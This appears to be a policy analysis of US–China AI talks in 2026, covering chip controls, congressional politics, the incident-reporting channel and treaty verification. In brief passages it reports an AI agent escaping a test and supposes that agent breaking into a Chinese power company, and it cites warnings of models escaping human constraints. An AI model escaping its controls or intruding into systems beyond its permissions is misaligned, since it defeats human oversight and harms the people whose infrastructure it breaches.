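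At present, models seem fairly easy to copy. Sullivan himself said in October 2026 that the American lead was about six months, and warned that trying to stay ahead should not come at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Computing power is much harder to copy, and it would matter more if superintelligence needed far larger training runs or if the country that could run the most copies of it would win.

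American policy also helps determine which world the two countries are in. Sullivan and Feldman note that export controls can make catching up harder, and that China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first. A strategy that relies on China not racing could therefore fail as soon as the United States reaches superintelligence.

### Congress, the president and the allies

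Selling more chips to China would be very unpopular in Congress. At Huang's hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the door to China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott also objected to Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so licensed renting would meet resistance too. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, was just as hostile to the chip sales, though she promised to fight for limits on AI development in the next Congress.

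Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). The new Congress may be more willing to restrict American AI companies, but no more willing to give China anything for restricting its own. Monitoring American laboratories would suit such a Congress better than offering China chips in exchange for inspections, although the monitoring would have to include Chinese inspectors.

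The United States would have trouble promising China that it would limit its own companies if it did not yet have the power to do so. Three proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would give the government some of the powers it needs to carry out an agreement: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also station government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

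President Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). Earlier that month he had said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). Limits that also applied to China would meet that condition. Brundage and Werner suggested in 2025 that Trump's liking for deals might make an AI deal possible.

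Beijing would still have to believe that an American concession would last. Washington published its worldwide licensing plan in January 2025, stopped enforcing it in May and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. It approved the H200 for China in December 2025 and tightened the rules on rented chips less than a year later. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably demand that the United States make its concessions first, which American critics of a deal would oppose.

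Some in Washington would prefer to avoid such a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating talks on AI risk as an arms control negotiation, even though the limits he has in mind for the United States are modest. Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control for AI entirely. By contrast, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach could provoke a conflict and is already making a global safety framework less likely.

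America's partners would also have a say. The Trump administration dropped the worldwide licensing plan after protests from companies and allied governments, and the November rule puts new restrictions on countries whose data centres a chip register would have to cover. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, have restricted their own sales to China under American pressure. If Washington reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia in return for inspections, the Dutch and Japanese governments would want the same for their companies. Tightening the controls further to strengthen Washington's negotiating position would require both countries to give up more sales, with no promise of a place in the talks.

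## The US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue of 2026

Washington and Beijing began talking about AI in 2026 without first settling what either would give up for an agreement. Their main forum is the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced that September. The dialogue is about AI in general, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for all AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Officials could therefore meet for years without discussing AI that far surpasses humans.

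### From nuclear weapons to AI incidents

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping this promise, because neither would let foreigners examine its launch systems. But the promise was easy to make because both governments already had good reason not to let a computer start a nuclear war.

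Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Neither government's account of the meetings explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But on 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

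The talks started in New York in September, during the eighth round of US–China trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

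Trade negotiators can bargain over AI, tariffs and chip sales together, which may help if China wants something in return for its cooperation. But a tariff dispute could also delay the AI talks. The generals and security officials who would have to accept inspectors are not leading these negotiations.

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi spoke beside him at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

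The two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House published the American text in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet from the end of the visit. China's State Council published its own version the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two versions match almost sentence for sentence, except that the Chinese text has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI".

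The name caused a small disagreement. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing said only that it respected Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and Chinese officials kept calling it AI.

### "Joint guardrails" in Shenzhen

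In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI that day, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs recounts in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international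 bodies but not to a private understanding with Xi.

Bessent gave a more specific account in a television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later said only that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The first version might require a person to approve every target an AI system picks. Under the second, a general could order an attack and let a swarm of drones choose the targets.

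In the official Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for their whole relationship rather than for AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
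|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange (September) | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Guardrails (November) | Agreed to do some jointly | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans must be involved | Not mentioned |

Xi may have made these commitments even though the Chinese account omits them, because such short summaries leave a lot out. But if only Washington has announced a commitment, Beijing can later interpret it as it likes or deny having made it.

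It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as a future event. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or they may have held a separate session without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

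### Confidence-building measures

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Lonergan describes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and make an accidental war less likely. She argues that they are not arms control, since they do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement.

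The United States and the Soviet Union used many such measures. They set up a hotline between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agreed in 1971 to warn each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. In September 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchanged messages about missile launches. The INF Treaty, signed three months later, used the same centres for its notifications. A channel built for emergencies can therefore later become part of a treaty's verification system.

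An AI incident channel could be useful well before that. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in 2026, and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack. A quick warning from Washington could help them shut the agent out and persuade Beijing not to retaliate.

The same example shows why the channel might go unused. By warning Beijing, Washington would reveal what its models could do and admit that it had lost control of one. Beijing might suspect that American spies had planned the break-in and were passing it off as an accident. Chinese officials would want to see the agent's logs before believing the warning, and the laboratory might consider those logs secret. Inspectors verifying a treaty face the same problem on a much larger scale.

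Bessent has said that each country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But public statements do not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. The channel would also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two armed forces have since maintained a working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

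A reporting channel also depends on governments admitting their own accidents. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat for the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and it would probably have told the same lie over a hotline for biological accidents. American companies and reporters have already publicized several AI break-ins, so Beijing can learn about many American incidents from the news. Washington has fewer other ways to learn about Chinese incidents, so it would gain more from honest reports but would also find it harder to check whether China was reporting honestly.

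### What the talks can prepare

Regular talks could give the two countries shared definitions, tests that both consider fair, and officials who know whom to call. Some of this work began in unofficial talks on AI and international security, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. Their experts have worked on a joint glossary of AI terms. Shared terms matter because an incident channel needs an agreed definition of an incident. The two governments do not yet use the same name for their own dialogue.

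Talks can also affect how much each country trusts the other. A record of honest warnings could make a later treaty easier to reach if the race is a trust dilemma, but trust alone would not help if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

But exchanging test results might change the two governments' incentives by persuading both that the danger is real. In the RAND model, when the gain from haste is 24, raising the expected loss from a shared catastrophe from 30 to 60 cuts the trust a state needs from 80% to 40%. Chinese officials would have to believe American test results, though, and they might suspect Washington of exaggerating the danger to slow China down. Joint tests would be more convincing.

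None of this would show Washington how many chips China has or whether it is hiding a training run. A country could report every accident in its known laboratories while operating a secret laboratory, so a limit on AI development would still need inspections.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different order of steps to the UN Security Council in September, according to Roytburg. Countries would first make small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts, which is easier because neither has to give anything up, but it provides no practice in verification.

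### China's official position

Beijing says it wants to keep talking to Washington, but it doesn't want the two countries to govern AI alone. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Earlier that month, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

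The United Nations suits China better than it suited the Soviet Union in 1946, because China can hope for support from many developing countries, while Moscow could expect to lose most votes. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate. One founding member, Pakistan, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Xi had a similar interest, since looser American chip controls were among his main requests on the September visit.

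Human control is the other constant in China's official position, and the concern predates the present talks. In a 2021 paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, China warned that the technology could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. She adds that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. By "human control", Beijing may therefore partly mean control by the Party.

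The phrase commits China to very little. A government could build superintelligence and claim that humans control it, as long as its engineers believed they could switch it off. An inspector can check whether a training run exceeds a size limit, but the two governments have not agreed on how to measure human control.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest Chinese warning about superintelligence appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

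Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Its weight depends on whose view it expresses, because *Qiushi* publishes both Xi's speeches, which set policy, and essays that do not. jacquesthibs points out that readers may take this essay as the journal's own view and that it does not call for slowing down.

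The essay is good evidence that people in the Party's senior institutions can discuss loss of control openly, but much weaker evidence that Xi would accept foreign inspectors to prevent it. Kokotajlo thought that fear of losing control could persuade Chinese leaders to support Plan A, and the essay suggests that this fear may be growing.

### Chinese policymakers and Chinese laboratories

Kyle Chan, an American researcher who studies China's technology policy, has testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, Beijing would give up less than Washington by agreeing not to build superintelligence. But it would also have less reason to accept intrusive inspections as protection against something it did not expect to happen soon.

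China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and it gives AI a central place. That is compatible with Chan's view, since a government can want the world's best industrial robots and medical software without wanting superintelligence. Such a government might accept a ceiling on the most capable models if it could keep using existing ones. It would resist general limits on chips much more strongly, because factories and hospitals need them too.

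Some Chinese laboratories are more ambitious, and their leaders now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly take artificial general intelligence seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, who has announced a road map to superintelligence, is at least a partial exception.

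This could matter a great deal for an agreement, because the strictest treaty proposals would restrict research on self-improvement. If Chinese companies succeed at it, their government could end up in a race it had not planned. American negotiators therefore need to know what the laboratories are doing as well as what Beijing intends, and they are unlikely to learn this from talks between a Treasury secretary and a vice premier.

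### Whether a treaty would bind Chinese officials and companies

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes international agreements to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One critique of the plan raises the question of whether such a treaty would bind officials and companies in a one-party state. Dodge and Hochberg assume that the Party would order companies to cheat, but the question also applies if the Party wants to comply and fails.

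Companies may be the easier half of the problem. Since 2023 Chinese developers have had to register many public AI services with the authorities, and in 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. With such powers, Beijing could impose a limit on training much faster than Washington, which would probably need a new law.

However, Chinese companies do not always do what Beijing wants. They still use American chips that regulators discourage them from buying, and Beijing may not know where the smuggled ones are. It could search for them, but local officials might protect a company that brought jobs and investment to their city.

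Officials are harder to bind, because the Party controls the courts. No Chinese judge could order the armed forces to close a secret laboratory that violated a treaty. Only the Party's leaders could do that, and they would first have to learn that the laboratory existed. Their generals might lie to them about it, as Soviet generals lied to Gorbachev.

Foreign inspection might therefore be useful to both Xi and Washington, since American inspectors would not risk their careers by reporting what they found. But few leaders would want a rival to learn before they did that their own army had disobeyed them. A joint inspection team could reduce the embarrassment by reporting to both governments at the same time.

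### American doubts about the talks

American sceptics have two main complaints, that the talks achieve too little and that they might harm American interests. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals. It expected later meetings to manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University forum, were also uncertain how much the new channels would deliver. Events over the following six months largely support these judgements. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have not announced any limits on AI development.

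Less evidence so far supports the fear that talks would lead Washington to weaken its chip controls. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence. China kept talking anyway, although it most wanted looser controls. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xiong, but earlier presidents had said the same.

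A third worry is that talks make China look responsible without requiring it to do anything. Roytburg observes that Xi's language about human control gave Beijing this advantage in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Washington could easily test Xi's sincerity by proposing that both governments publish the same text on AI in military decisions. If Beijing refused, Americans would have some idea of how far the "joint guardrails" went. If it agreed, both countries would have made a public promise, though neither could yet check that the other was keeping it.
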